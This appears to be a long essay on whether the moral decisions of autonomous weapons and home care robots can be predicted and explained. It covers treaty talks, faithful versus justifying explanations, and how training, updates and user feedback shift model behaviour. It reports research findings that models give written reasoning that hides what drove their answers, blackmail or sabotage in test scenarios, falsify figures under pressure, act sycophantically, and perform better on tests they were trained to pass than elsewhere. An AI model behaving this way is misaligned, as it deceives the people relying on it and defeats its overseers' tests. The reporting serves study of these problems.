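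Commanders must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, wherever and whenever the weapon is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee, but they do not have to predict each strike. The ICRC thinks commanders can ensure this lawfulness only if they tightly restrict the targets and the surroundings, so that few outcomes are possible. Most autonomous weapons now in use meet such conditions. They attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and a human supervisor can usually stop them.

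Even a deterministic machine has foreseeable effects only if someone knows what will trigger it. A landmine, which the ICRC counts as a crude autonomous weapon, explodes when someone steps on it, but the person who lays it cannot foresee whether that will be a soldier or a child.

Weapons that coordinate as a swarm may develop behaviour that their users can describe only in probabilities. The ICRC also finds it hard to accept that a commander could then anticipate the effects well enough. Armies lawfully use artillery shells, which scatter at random too, but a gunner chooses the point around which the shells will scatter and knows roughly how far they can stray. A commander may not know any comparable limit for a swarm.

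The ICRC makes a point about context in this area of law that is similar to the particularist's. It says that deciding who is a combatant takes judgements about context and values that no formula can fully capture. For example, a soldier who surrenders is protected from then on. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while, which may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

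US policy has dealt with the problem mainly through testing and approval. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 required weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also called for realistic tests of whether a weapon works as expected against enemies who adapt. A weapon that could not complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended had to break off or get further instructions. The directive did not ban any category of autonomous weapon.

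#### The search for a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has wanted a new treaty on autonomous weapons since May 2021. Its *Autonomous weapons* recommends a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Governments have discussed the issue in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon.

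The experts' drafts changed a good deal on predictability. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It adds that states should ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, and that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission through real-time learning. It does not use the word "predictability". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued that people can't adequately understand a weapon's effects without predictability. By July 2026, according to the ICRC, the draft contained both the prohibition and a separate requirement of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

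The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report a few days later, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He mentioned a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, but he didn't mention predictability. His summary was too brief to show whether the July wording had survived. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced large changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) likewise describes the report as falling short of the group's progress, but sufficient as a basis for negotiations.

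Governments also disagreed about what the wording would commit them to. Just before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the clause on anticipating and limiting effects only reflected duties that each state already had. Russia told the later session that existing law was sufficient and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia's claim about harm resembles the argument that a better moral judge should be free to surprise people. Even if autonomous weapons did reduce harm on average, that wouldn't meet the legal requirement, because the law applies to each attack separately. A weapon that killed fewer civilians overall could still make strikes that no commander was entitled to order.

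The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what should happen next. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the US preferred voluntary norms, while Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The CCW decides by consensus, so the majority had to make concessions. Løvold (2026) describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

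That deletion matters for predictability because the ICRC has proposed prohibiting unpredictable weapons. The experts may still write a prohibition into their text, but their mandate no longer calls for one. They will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states have put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The existing ban on indiscriminate weapons still applies to unpredictable weapons, but for now each government decides for itself how predictable a weapon must be to satisfy that ban.

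## Must a robot's moral decisions be understandable?

A patient can predict a robot's decision perfectly and still not understand it. She may know that her care robot messages the nurse whenever she refuses a dose twice, without knowing why it does so or whether she should object. To work that out, she depends on what the robot or its makers tell her. She can check her predictions against what the robot does, but nothing she sees at home will show whether its explanation is true.

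### Three answers to one question

In a hypothetical case, the robot follows a crude rule of notifying the nurse after any second refusal, whether the patient refuses a vitamin or a heart drug. The manufacturer chose the rule to protect itself from lawsuits. The patient refuses her heart drug twice, the robot notifies the nurse, and the patient asks why.

| What the robot answers | Kind of answer | Does it report what produced the decision? |
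|---|---|---|
| "You refused twice, and I notify the nurse after every second refusal." | Faithful explanation | Yes |
| "Missing two doses of this drug could give you a stroke, and preventing that matters more than your privacy." | Justification | No, and it doesn't claim to |
| "I weighed the danger to your heart against your privacy, and the danger was greater." | Unfaithful explanation | No, although it claims to |

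The patient could easily take the justification as an account of what went on inside the robot, because people given a good reason for an act tend to assume the agent acted for that reason.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use a distinction from philosophy to separate explaining a decision from justifying it. A *motivating* reason moves someone to act, and a *normative* reason counts in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood to get the transfusion service's test result. His wish to be tested explains the donation completely but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

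The robot's case is the reverse of John's. Avoiding a stroke is a good reason to tell the nurse, but it played no part in the robot's decision. (A robot may not have motives in John's sense. The counterpart is whatever combination of inputs and rules produced its choice.) The next time the patient refuses a vitamin twice, the robot will message the nurse again, even though there is no stroke to prevent. The faithful explanation would have let her predict this, but the justification, though sound, would have misled her about how the robot handles vitamins.

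### What a stated reason does to blame and trust

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* that a robot facing conflicting norms must break one to follow the other, and that people may disapprove of the breach or lose trust in the robot. Psychologists have therefore asked what a robot could say to limit these reactions.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with a total of 3,596 people. They compared explanations, which say why the robot acted, with justifications, which also say what norms and values the action upheld. Justifications did more to soften moral disapproval and restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even when the person judging the robot thought it had made the wrong choice. The proposed interpretation is that people blame the robot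 for the particular act but credit it with a general competence to make trustworthy decisions. On that reading, a patient could still resent the message to the nurse but be willing to keep the robot.

An earlier experiment found a similar advantage for answers that mention norms. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), someone asks a robot in a shop why it didn't walk out with everything it was holding. The robot replies that doing so would have broken a rule against leaving with things it hadn't bought. People found these answers easier to understand than those in two comparison versions. They also trusted the robot's ability to follow norms more than in one of those versions. The robot's explanation is also its justification here, because it cites a norm that it actually follows.

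Other research suggests that explaining a moral choice does not always fully restore trust. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared two explanations that a human or robotic partner gave after a hazard. The partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat, or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting the error repaired every measured aspect of trustworthiness. Explaining the choice repaired only people's view of the partner's ability, and left its benevolence and integrity in doubt. Whether the partner was a human or a robot made no difference.

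This only appears to contradict the finding about justifications. The partner's reason put the mission ahead of the people exposed to the hazard, who could hardly be expected to share that priority. A care robot that said "I notified the nurse to keep my maker out of court" would also be giving a true reason, but doing so probably wouldn't improve its reputation.

In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, a robot explained its morally ambiguous behaviour as good for itself, good for others, morally good, logical or normal. When people watched the robot on video, the explanation it gave had no significant effect on how they judged its morality or how much they trusted it. When they were in the room with it, the effects were still small, though people held it less responsible for some actions if it called them normal. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review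 of apologies, denials, promises and explanations that found mixed results for all four.

The justification experiments are by far the largest source of evidence comparing the two kinds of answer, so it is reasonable to believe that naming a value usually helps more than naming a cause. How much it helps may depend on the home. A patient who wants the messages to stop may care more about a setting that stops them than about why the robot sends them.

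### When a false reason works as well

A justification sounds the same whether or not the value it names influenced the decision. If the sentence about the stroke restores the patient's trust in a robot that weighs risks carefully, it should restore just as much trust in a robot that only counts to two.

Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, came close to testing this. They told 292 Americans a story in which a person or the humanoid robot Nao offers a cookie and, in some versions, two dollars for eating it. The person or robot says the cookies are left over from a meal with friends. Participants rated how plausible it was that such an agent had just eaten cookies with friends, giving the human an average of 5.45 out of 7 and the robot 2.75. Participants who found it more plausible trusted the agent more, suspected fewer bad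 intentions and were more likely to take the cookie.

Nao can't eat, so the people who found its story plausible were trusting a robot based on a false story, though the study doesn't prove that plausibility caused the trust. It measured plausibility with a single question and didn't vary it, and trusting people may find more things plausible. Lebrun and colleagues recommend that robots give explanations that fit what people believe robots can do. This is sensible if the explanations are also true, but a manufacturer could follow the advice with false ones. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* warns that a robot that is no better at its task than before may talk people into trusting it when they shouldn't.

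People don't condemn every untruth from a robot. Rosero and colleagues had 498 people read one of three stories and rate their approval from −100 to +100:

| What the robot does | Average approval | How deceptive (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, that her dead husband will be home soon | +22.7 | 62.4 |
| Complains to a co-worker of soreness that it can't feel | −39.3 | 60.4 |
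| Cleans a holiday rental while secretly filming the guest | −74.6 | 78.3 |

Participants found the lie to Maria and the invented soreness about equally deceptive, but approved only of the lie to Maria. When Rosero and colleagues asked how they would justify the robot's conduct, 98 of the 169 people who read about Maria mentioned sparing her feelings or preventing harm. Only 38 of 161 offered one of the common justifications for the filming, and 58 said nothing could justify it. The stories differed in many ways besides the type of deception, so the comparison is rough.

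Maria's case does not justify care robots in telling other patients kind falsehoods about their reasons, because Maria can't retain the truth or do anything with it. If a robot falsely tells a competent patient that it weighed her heart against her privacy, she will use that explanation to decide what to refuse next time, and she will decide badly. A robot that quietly messages the nurse is also more like the cleaner with the camera than like Maria's assistant.

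#### Do AI systems report their real reasons?

Many robots now rely on language models to talk, and a language model can produce a fluent account of a decision without access to what caused it, even if the manufacturer doesn't intend this.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what determined their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models gave other reasons for the answer. Both models date from early 2025 and the rates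 for newer ones may well differ, but the experiment shows that a detailed chain of reasons can leave out what determined the answer.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a simpler case, tracing how a model added 36 and 59. One set of internal pathways estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the one, as schools teach. Its answer was correct, and the method it described also works, but the model had not used that method.

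Software designed to explain other software's decisions has its own problems. Babic and colleagues describe LIME, a leading example. If a complex model refuses Steve a loan, LIME builds a much simpler model that also refuses him, and reports what the simple model relied on, perhaps his income or debts. If Stacey asks about her own refusal, LIME builds a different simple model, because each one approximates the complex model only for cases close to the one being explained. Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalization. That seems a little harsh, since a good approximation could at least tell Steve which small change would have got him the loan. But the explanation describes the simple model rather than the one that made the decision, and Steve can't tell how closely the two match.

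A robot's decisions are harder to explain than loan software's in two ways. According to *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (2026), whole sequences of earlier decisions cause a robot's behaviour, and its sensors are noisy and uncertain. If a robot messages a nurse, for example, the explanation may start with what its microphone picked up the day before.

An investigator can still test a stated reason, much as Chen and colleagues did, by changing the factor it names and seeing whether the decision changes. If the care robot says that the danger to the patient's heart decided the matter, the investigator can run the same refusals through its software with a vitamin in place of the heart drug. If the robot still notifies the nurse, the reason it gave was false. The test can mislead when either of two factors was enough on its own, because removing one then changes nothing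 even though it contributed. The test also requires a copy of the software and a record of what the robot sensed, neither of which the patient has.

Babic and colleagues also object to unfaithful explanations on practical grounds, saying that people become more disillusioned with a system when they discover that its explanation was false. This argument would not persuade a company that expected nobody to find out.

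### Who is owed an account

Three arguments support a duty to make a robot's moral decisions understandable. They start from different complaints that the patient might make.

A person wronged by a robot's decision might complain that nobody will answer for it. She is entitled to compensation, and also to have somebody explain why the decision was made and either defend it or admit that it was wrong. The robot can't do this, so the task passes to the people who built it or put it in her home. They can answer for the decision only if they can find out why the robot made it, so they ought not to deploy a robot whose decisions they have no means of tracing.

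The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it would be unjust to hold the makers or operators of a machine that keeps learning responsible for what it does. People are normally responsible for a machine's actions if they know the relevant facts and have control over it, but neither group can predict what such a machine will do. He concluded that society must either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

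An explanation given afterwards can't close this gap, because the gap comes from a lack of control beforehand. But it can show that the gap is smaller than it looks. The robot's records might show that the nurse entered the figures for the wrong drug, or that the manufacturer knew the microphone mishears people when the television is on. In either case, somebody did have control. Even if the records show nothing like this, the company chose to sell a machine it couldn't predict, and it can be held responsible for that choice.

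Without prompting, observers don't always consider the people behind a robot. In the study by Rosero and colleagues, 111 of the 161 people who read about the secret filming said the owner or manager of the property was also being deceptive. Among those who read about Maria, 132 said nobody but the robot had deceived her. A robot that gives moral reasons in its own voice may encourage people to consider only the robot.

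Alternatively, the patient may want the decision changed. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2025) argues that people affected by an AI system's decisions have a right to understand how the outcome came about and to challenge it. The premise linking these rights is that nobody can challenge a decision effectively without knowing what to dispute. The paper also argues that current explanation methods focus too much on describing the system.

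The kind of explanation the patient needs depends on what went wrong. If she said "later" and the robot recorded "no", she needs the causal explanation to find the mistake. The justification, that the nurse ought to know about a second refusal of a heart drug, would be correct but wouldn't reveal that she never refused. If the robot heard her correctly but she thinks no machine should report a competent adult's refusal, she needs the justification so that she can argue with it, because the causal explanation would only repeat what she already knows. A right to contest decisions therefore supports a right to both the causal explanation and the justification.

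The last argument is that people should trust a robot as much as it deserves and no more, which researchers call *calibrated* trust, and that understanding its decisions helps them do so. This assumes that explanations help people tell good decisions from bad ones, but often they don't. A persuasive explanation can raise trust in both. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that a robot's explanations even made people feel better able to predict its actions. The trust argument therefore supports only faithful explanations that the listener can compare with something she knows. For example, she can check "You refused at nine and again at noon" against her own memory.

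### Doing without explanations

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that in medicine, an AI system's accuracy should matter more than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors already prescribe treatments that nobody fully understands. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which has relieved pain for decades although researchers are still working out how. People trust it because of clinical trials and the agencies that review them, so they don't need to understand a treatment to trust it.

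Babic and colleagues argue that understanding an algorithm isn't sufficient for trusting it either. They imagine an algorithm that ranks patients for donated organs by fair and sensible criteria, except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. A person who fully understood this algorithm would trust it less.

Their example also counts against relying on a track record. Few patients drive red sports cars, so the algorithm's results might look excellent in a trial. To find the fault, somebody would have to look inside the algorithm or know to check the sports-car owners separately. The loss of trust that Babic and colleagues describe ought to happen, and it happens only because someone understood the algorithm.

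The comparison with paracetamol has another weakness when the decision is moral. Researchers testing a painkiller can ask patients whether their pain has gone. If they tested the care robot, they could count strokes and unnecessary calls to the nurse, but they couldn't count correct decisions until somebody had specified when a patient's privacy should give way to her health. Measuring moral reliability therefore requires a standard, and that standard has to be justified. Babic and colleagues accept this, saying that a system people can't understand may still deserve trust if it is both reliable and justifiable.

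#### Explaining the decision instead of the machine

Scott Robbins, also writing in 2019, thought that the demand for explanations was misdirected because it should apply to the decision rather than to the doctor or algorithm that made it. Robbins also saw a problem with requiring a machine to decide only on acceptable grounds. To check that it does, people need a list of those grounds, but if they have such a list, they could write an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

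Babic and colleagues like the distinction but reject the catch, because people can agree on what counts without agreeing on how much it counts. A law school might decide to admit students on their college grades and an entrance test alone, and still use machine learning to find the combination that picks out the most talented. The Andersons' medicine robot is a moral example, since it was given its duties but learned how to rank them. This answers Robbins's catch, but the patient still has a reason to look inside the machine. She probably agrees that her health, autonomy and privacy all count, but she disputes the weights the machine learned to give them.

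#### A double standard?

John Zerilli and colleagues asked in a 2019 paper whether people hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than they hold each other. Human decision-makers can't report what went on in their brains, and their accounts of their own motives are often wrong. People still accept explanations from each other in terms of beliefs and aims, and Zerilli and colleagues argued that it is unreasonable to demand more detailed ones from machines.

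Babic and colleagues make a similar point about courts. An American appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are good and whether there were legal errors. The appeal judge doesn't investigate whether, for example, a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor was really moved by sympathy for the police. Babic and colleagues conclude that people affected by automated decisions should have "a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation".

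They mention one exception in a footnote: evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe would be relevant. For robots, this exception may cover many cases. A rule that a manufacturer adopted to avoid lawsuits or sell more monitoring subscriptions gives the patient the same grounds as a bribe would for suspecting that the stated reasons hide somebody else's interests. She can't discover this from the justification, however good it is.

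Courts can also ignore a judge's motives because they have other protections. A judge has a career and a reputation to lose, hears both sides in public, and decides one case at a time. A care robot has none of these constraints, and the same hidden rule may be running in every home that uses such a robot.

The double-standard objection succeeds against the most ambitious demands for explanation. We don't expect a nurse to explain her decisions by describing her neurons, and a list of the robot's numerical parameters would be no use to a patient. But a nurse who phoned a patient's family about a refused pill would have to say what she had noticed and why she thought it serious enough to call, and her employer would treat lying about it as misconduct. Holding the robot to the same standard therefore still requires it to give a short, true explanation in ordinary terms.

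#### How much to explain

Not every choice needs an individual justification. Babic and colleagues suggest that such justifications would be pointless for high-speed share trading, but that patients could have a right to them when a system distributes scarce medical care. For decisions in between, people could apply for one. A care robot makes all three kinds of choice in a single morning. It need not explain why it gave a reminder at 8:58 instead of 9:00. It should explain why it messaged the nurse without waiting for the patient to ask, and it should explain why it accepted a refusal if someone wants to know.

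Babic and colleagues give several reasons for requiring justifications. Justifications expose the powerful to criticism, since others can examine a stated reason even if it is false. They also make people stop and think, and they treat the person who lost out as someone who is owed a reason. Babic and colleagues say that merely keeping that person quiet would be a poor reason to require a justification.

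They doubt that machines should compose justifications, because facts about what people prefer can't settle which values ought to come first. If they are right, the care robot shouldn't give moral arguments for its decisions. It could tell the patient the cause, "you refused twice, and my rule is to tell the nurse", and where to find the manufacturer's defense of that rule. This would soothe her less than a speech about her heart, and the experiments suggest that it would repair less trust. But she could distinguish descriptions of the robot's behavior from claims that somebody is prepared to defend.

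### Recorders, standards and European law

A faithful explanation requires a record of what the robot sensed and did. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal state. After an accident, investigators could use the data to work out what the robot did and why.

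For the care robot, an entry might contain the audio of the patient's reply, the software's label "refusal", the number of missed doses, the options the robot considered and the one it chose. An investigator could quickly see that the software had mistaken "later" for "no". However, the recorder doesn't interpret the data it stores. If a large learned model picked the option, the record shows the model's inputs and output, and the investigator has to run experiments on the model to find out what made the difference. The record also contains details of someone's private life, so somebody has to decide who may open it and how long to keep it.

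The draft of the IEEE's transparency standard grades what users and investigators receive separately. At level 5, the highest for users, the robot explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs. Because the grades are separate, a manufacturer could build a robot that reaches level 3 for users by answering a patient's questions fluently, but only level 2 for investigators because its log leaves out the reasons they would need to check those answers. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of what the system did, so an invented reason wouldn't count. But honesty is hard to certify without the fuller log, so it would make sense for the standard, which is voluntary, to require the explanations and the fuller log together.

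The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is not. It contains three kinds of duty that bear on a care robot:

- *Disclosure.* Providers must make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious. The Act applies this duty from 2 August 2026. A machine that rolls up to the bed with a tray of pills will usually satisfy it by its appearance.
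- *Records and instructions.* A system that the Act classes as high-risk must log events automatically, and it must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone these to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.
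- *Explanation.* Someone whom a decision significantly affects can ask the organisation that made it for a clear account of the part the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision.

The right to an explanation probably doesn't cover the patient. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on a system from the list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. A care robot is more likely to count as high-risk because it is a medical device, and the right doesn't extend to systems that are high-risk only for that reason. The home-care company would receive instructions for interpreting the robot's output, and an investigator might read its log. But a patient who asked the robot why it told the nurse would have no clear right under the Act to a true answer.

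## How learning and adaptation change what can be foreseen

If programmers write the rule that decides when a care robot messages the nurse, people can read that rule before the robot enters anyone's home. A robot that learned the rule from examples may have no readable version of it, so the patient, the nurse and the regulator have to rely on tests and on experience of the robot. How well these predict the robot's later behaviour depends largely on whether it has stopped learning.

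### Frozen robots and robots that keep learning

A manufacturer can stop training a robot before selling it. Such a *frozen* robot may be hard to understand, but testers can examine the same decision rule that it will use with patients. An adaptive system keeps changing its rule, so a test describes only the version tested.

If a robot that does not learn has dealt with 300 refusals of heart drugs and has never phoned a patient's family, the true rate of such calls is at most about 1% at the 95% confidence level, provided that future refusals resemble past ones. If the robot instead learns from each week's events and has dealt with only 10 refusals since its last change, those 10 alone show only that the rate is below about 26%. Most changes are probably small, so the other 290 refusals still provide some evidence, but somebody would have to test the new version to find out how small the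 change was.

A frozen robot can also seem to learn. If it keeps notes on the patient and consults them before each decision, its response to a refusal may change from month to month even though its rule stays the same. Testers can try the rule with sample notes, but not with every set of notes that a year in someone's home might produce.

### Why a frozen robot can still surprise people

Training can give a robot priorities that nobody deliberately chose. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *RobotValues*, asked ten vision-language models to choose among possible actions in 8,707 invented household scenes. These models take in both pictures and text, and roboticists use them to plan robots' actions. Without instructions about which value to put first, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the researchers told them to put a different value first,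 they chose a suitable action only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice. Even models that could correctly identify which value an action served usually failed to choose the action that served the requested value. Most of the models were small, and larger ones may follow such instructions better.

If the nurse sets a robot like this to put privacy first, the setting may have no effect, and the robot will keep messaging her about refusals. In that case she has lost policy-level predictability without realising it, because she thinks she knows the robot's priority. The patient, who has watched the robot for a month, may predict its behaviour better than she can.

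The people who train a model can't easily work out its values from their training materials either. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical final training in how to behave can still adopt different values because they were trained on different documents earlier. Models that start out the same can also come to behave differently after different final training. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares two versions of the model Llama 3.1, one with final training by Meta and the other by the research institute Ai2. Meta's version acted against its own moral judgement more often under pressure than without it, while Ai2's showed no measurable increase. A robot maker that buys a model and adds its own training on what to do when someone refuses medicine therefore can't foresee the general pattern of the robot's choices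 from that added training alone.

#### Unfamiliar situations

A robot that has learned from ordinary refusals may meet a patient who is fasting for Ramadan and refuses only her daytime doses. Whether its training carries over to her is hard to tell in advance. The best evidence on this comes from language models in offices. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. They then gave copies of the model different extra training. (A token is a word or part of one.)

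| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in near-copies of the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

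Training on the near-copies improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The model trained on the advice did best in an audit, even though advising a person is quite unlike facing a dilemma oneself. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught reasons as well as right answers. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs also cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

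Test results could mislead a regulator, as the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. It had trained on imitations of the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone during them, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a manufacturer that trains its robot on refused pills and then tests it on refused pills will report excellent figures. Those figures help a regulator predict how the robot usually handles refused pills, but they are little help in predicting how it would treat the fasting patient or one who refuses dinner.

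Some moral training carries over, but developers can't yet count on it. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, often carries over poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, and one of its stated aims is to anticipate how training will change them.

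The patient also cannot assume that a robot will stop and ask when a case is new to it. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that models planning robots' actions often went ahead with instructions they should have declined.

#### Wording and irrelevant details

A learned rule can depend on details that no observer would think relevant. In one of the tests by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, probably because safety training had tied good behaviour to a character called Claude. A family that renames its care robot would not expect the new name to affect when the robot calls the nurse.

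*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) found that simple, realistic changes to the input could easily overturn vision-language models' moral judgements. A patient who says "no" on Monday and "not for me, thanks" on Tuesday thinks she has given the same answer twice. If the robot accepts one refusal and reports the other, she can no longer predict its individual acts, and watching it more carefully won't help unless she happens to notice which words matter.

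It would be a moral fault for a robot's commitments to vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations, even if nobody needed to predict the robot. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) points out that the main traditions in ethics all presuppose that an agent's commitments don't vary in this way. However, models are more sensitive to some details than others. Twelve models that Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *ABHBench* scored between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1 for making the same moral choices whatever order the options came in.

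#### Random sampling

Language models usually calculate probabilities for the next word and then pick one partly at random. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, a small model called OLMo-3 played Dana, a hospital administrator. The average emergency-room wait was 38 minutes, and the hospital would get a bonus, which paid for Dana's own job, if the figure was under 30. When the model judged Dana's situation from outside, it consistently said that she should enter the true figure. When it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 runs out of 32. (The options also appeared in a new order each time, so the sampling may not explain all of the variation.)

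Anyone who knows the odds can predict how often a robot that decides partly by chance will make each choice (policy-level predictability), but no one, including its makers, can reliably predict what it will do in a given case (act-level predictability). This also makes accidents harder to investigate, because running the same refusal through the software again may not reproduce the decision that caused the harm.

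### What changes after the robot moves in

Robots that keep changing present all these difficulties, and the changes add more. The simplest change is an update from the manufacturer. Han and colleagues gave one of their models extra training in following instructions about values. When the requested value conflicted with the model's usual preference, the share of suitable choices rose from 18% to 78%. This was an improvement, but anyone who had learned to predict the old version would now be wrong about most of those cases.

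An update can also change moral choices unrelated to it. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on a small set of economic games. One learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other also learned to weigh what would happen if everybody acted the same way. The researchers then asked both versions about self-driving cars, which were not part of the training. Both approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but only the self-interested version became less willing to buy such a car if family members would be riding in it.

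Replacing a model with a closely related one can have a larger effect, and an ordinary test may miss it. In *ABHBench*, Li and colleagues asked models to imagine being an android. GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini both agreed every time to sacrifice another android to save a human. When the android had to kill another android for information that would keep humans safe, GPT-4.1 mini agreed every time, but GPT-4.1 agreed only 5% of the time. A manufacturer that switched from one to the other to save money and tested only the first scenario would have found no difference.

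After an update, the patient can no longer predict what the robot will do from her experience of living with it. She may not know this, since the robot looks and sounds the same as before. The update also makes the regulator's test results out of date.

#### Adapting to each user

Robots can also adapt to the people they live with. If the patient scolds the robot whenever it messages the nurse, the robot may learn to send the message after a third refusal instead of a second. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* found a risk that stronger models give way to users like this, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*.

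Once a robot has adapted to its patient, the patient may find it easier to predict, but the nurse loses policy-level predictability. Suppose she supervises 20 homes, and the patient in each one refuses a heart drug twice on one day in ten. All the robots were originally programmed to report this, so when she heard nothing, she could assume that nobody had refused twice. If six of the robots have learned to wait for a third refusal, she will miss about three double refusals every five days. She can't tell which six they are, because she also hears nothing from a robot whose patient hasn't refused twice. A regulator can no longer give one description that fits every robot, since there are now several versions.

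#### Deliberate mis-teaching

People can also deliberately teach a robot to behave badly. The classic case is Tay, the chatbot that Twitter users coaxed into racist and sexist remarks in March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Its programmers could no longer make even the most basic policy-level prediction, that it would remain polite. According to Alaieri and Vellino, Microsoft accepted a kind of "meta-responsibility" for failing to foresee the attack, while many people blamed Tay itself.

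The weakness Tay exposed could affect any machine that learns from whoever talks to it, though Tay is a poor guide to how current models speak. For example, a patient's son who is tired of calls from the nurse might mark every message the robot sends as a mistake. He would then know what to expect from the robot, but the nurse and his mother would not. The damage is limited in one home, but if the manufacturer pools feedback from all its robots, a few determined people could affect patients they have never met.

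### What models call right and what they do

One way to predict a robot's behavior is to ask it what it would do, which the IEEE's draft standard would allow users to do at its higher levels. The answers help only if they match what the robot later does.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) examined part of this question with six language models and 1,296 prompts. In each prompt, someone witnesses an assault, fraud or burglary, and the wrongdoer may be anyone from a stranger to a relative of the witness. The researchers asked the models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

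The models rated reporting as right in more than 90% of cases on average, and also answered that they would report in more than 90%. But they predicted that other people would report only about half the time, and less often when the wrongdoer was a friend or relative. The study had no data on what real witnesses do, so it can't show whether that prediction is accurate.

A patient who thinks of her robot as a companion might expect it to keep her refusal of a pill private, as a friend might. A robot with a model like these could describe such loyalty well and still report her. Refusing a pill isn't a crime, though, so the models might be more discreet about it.

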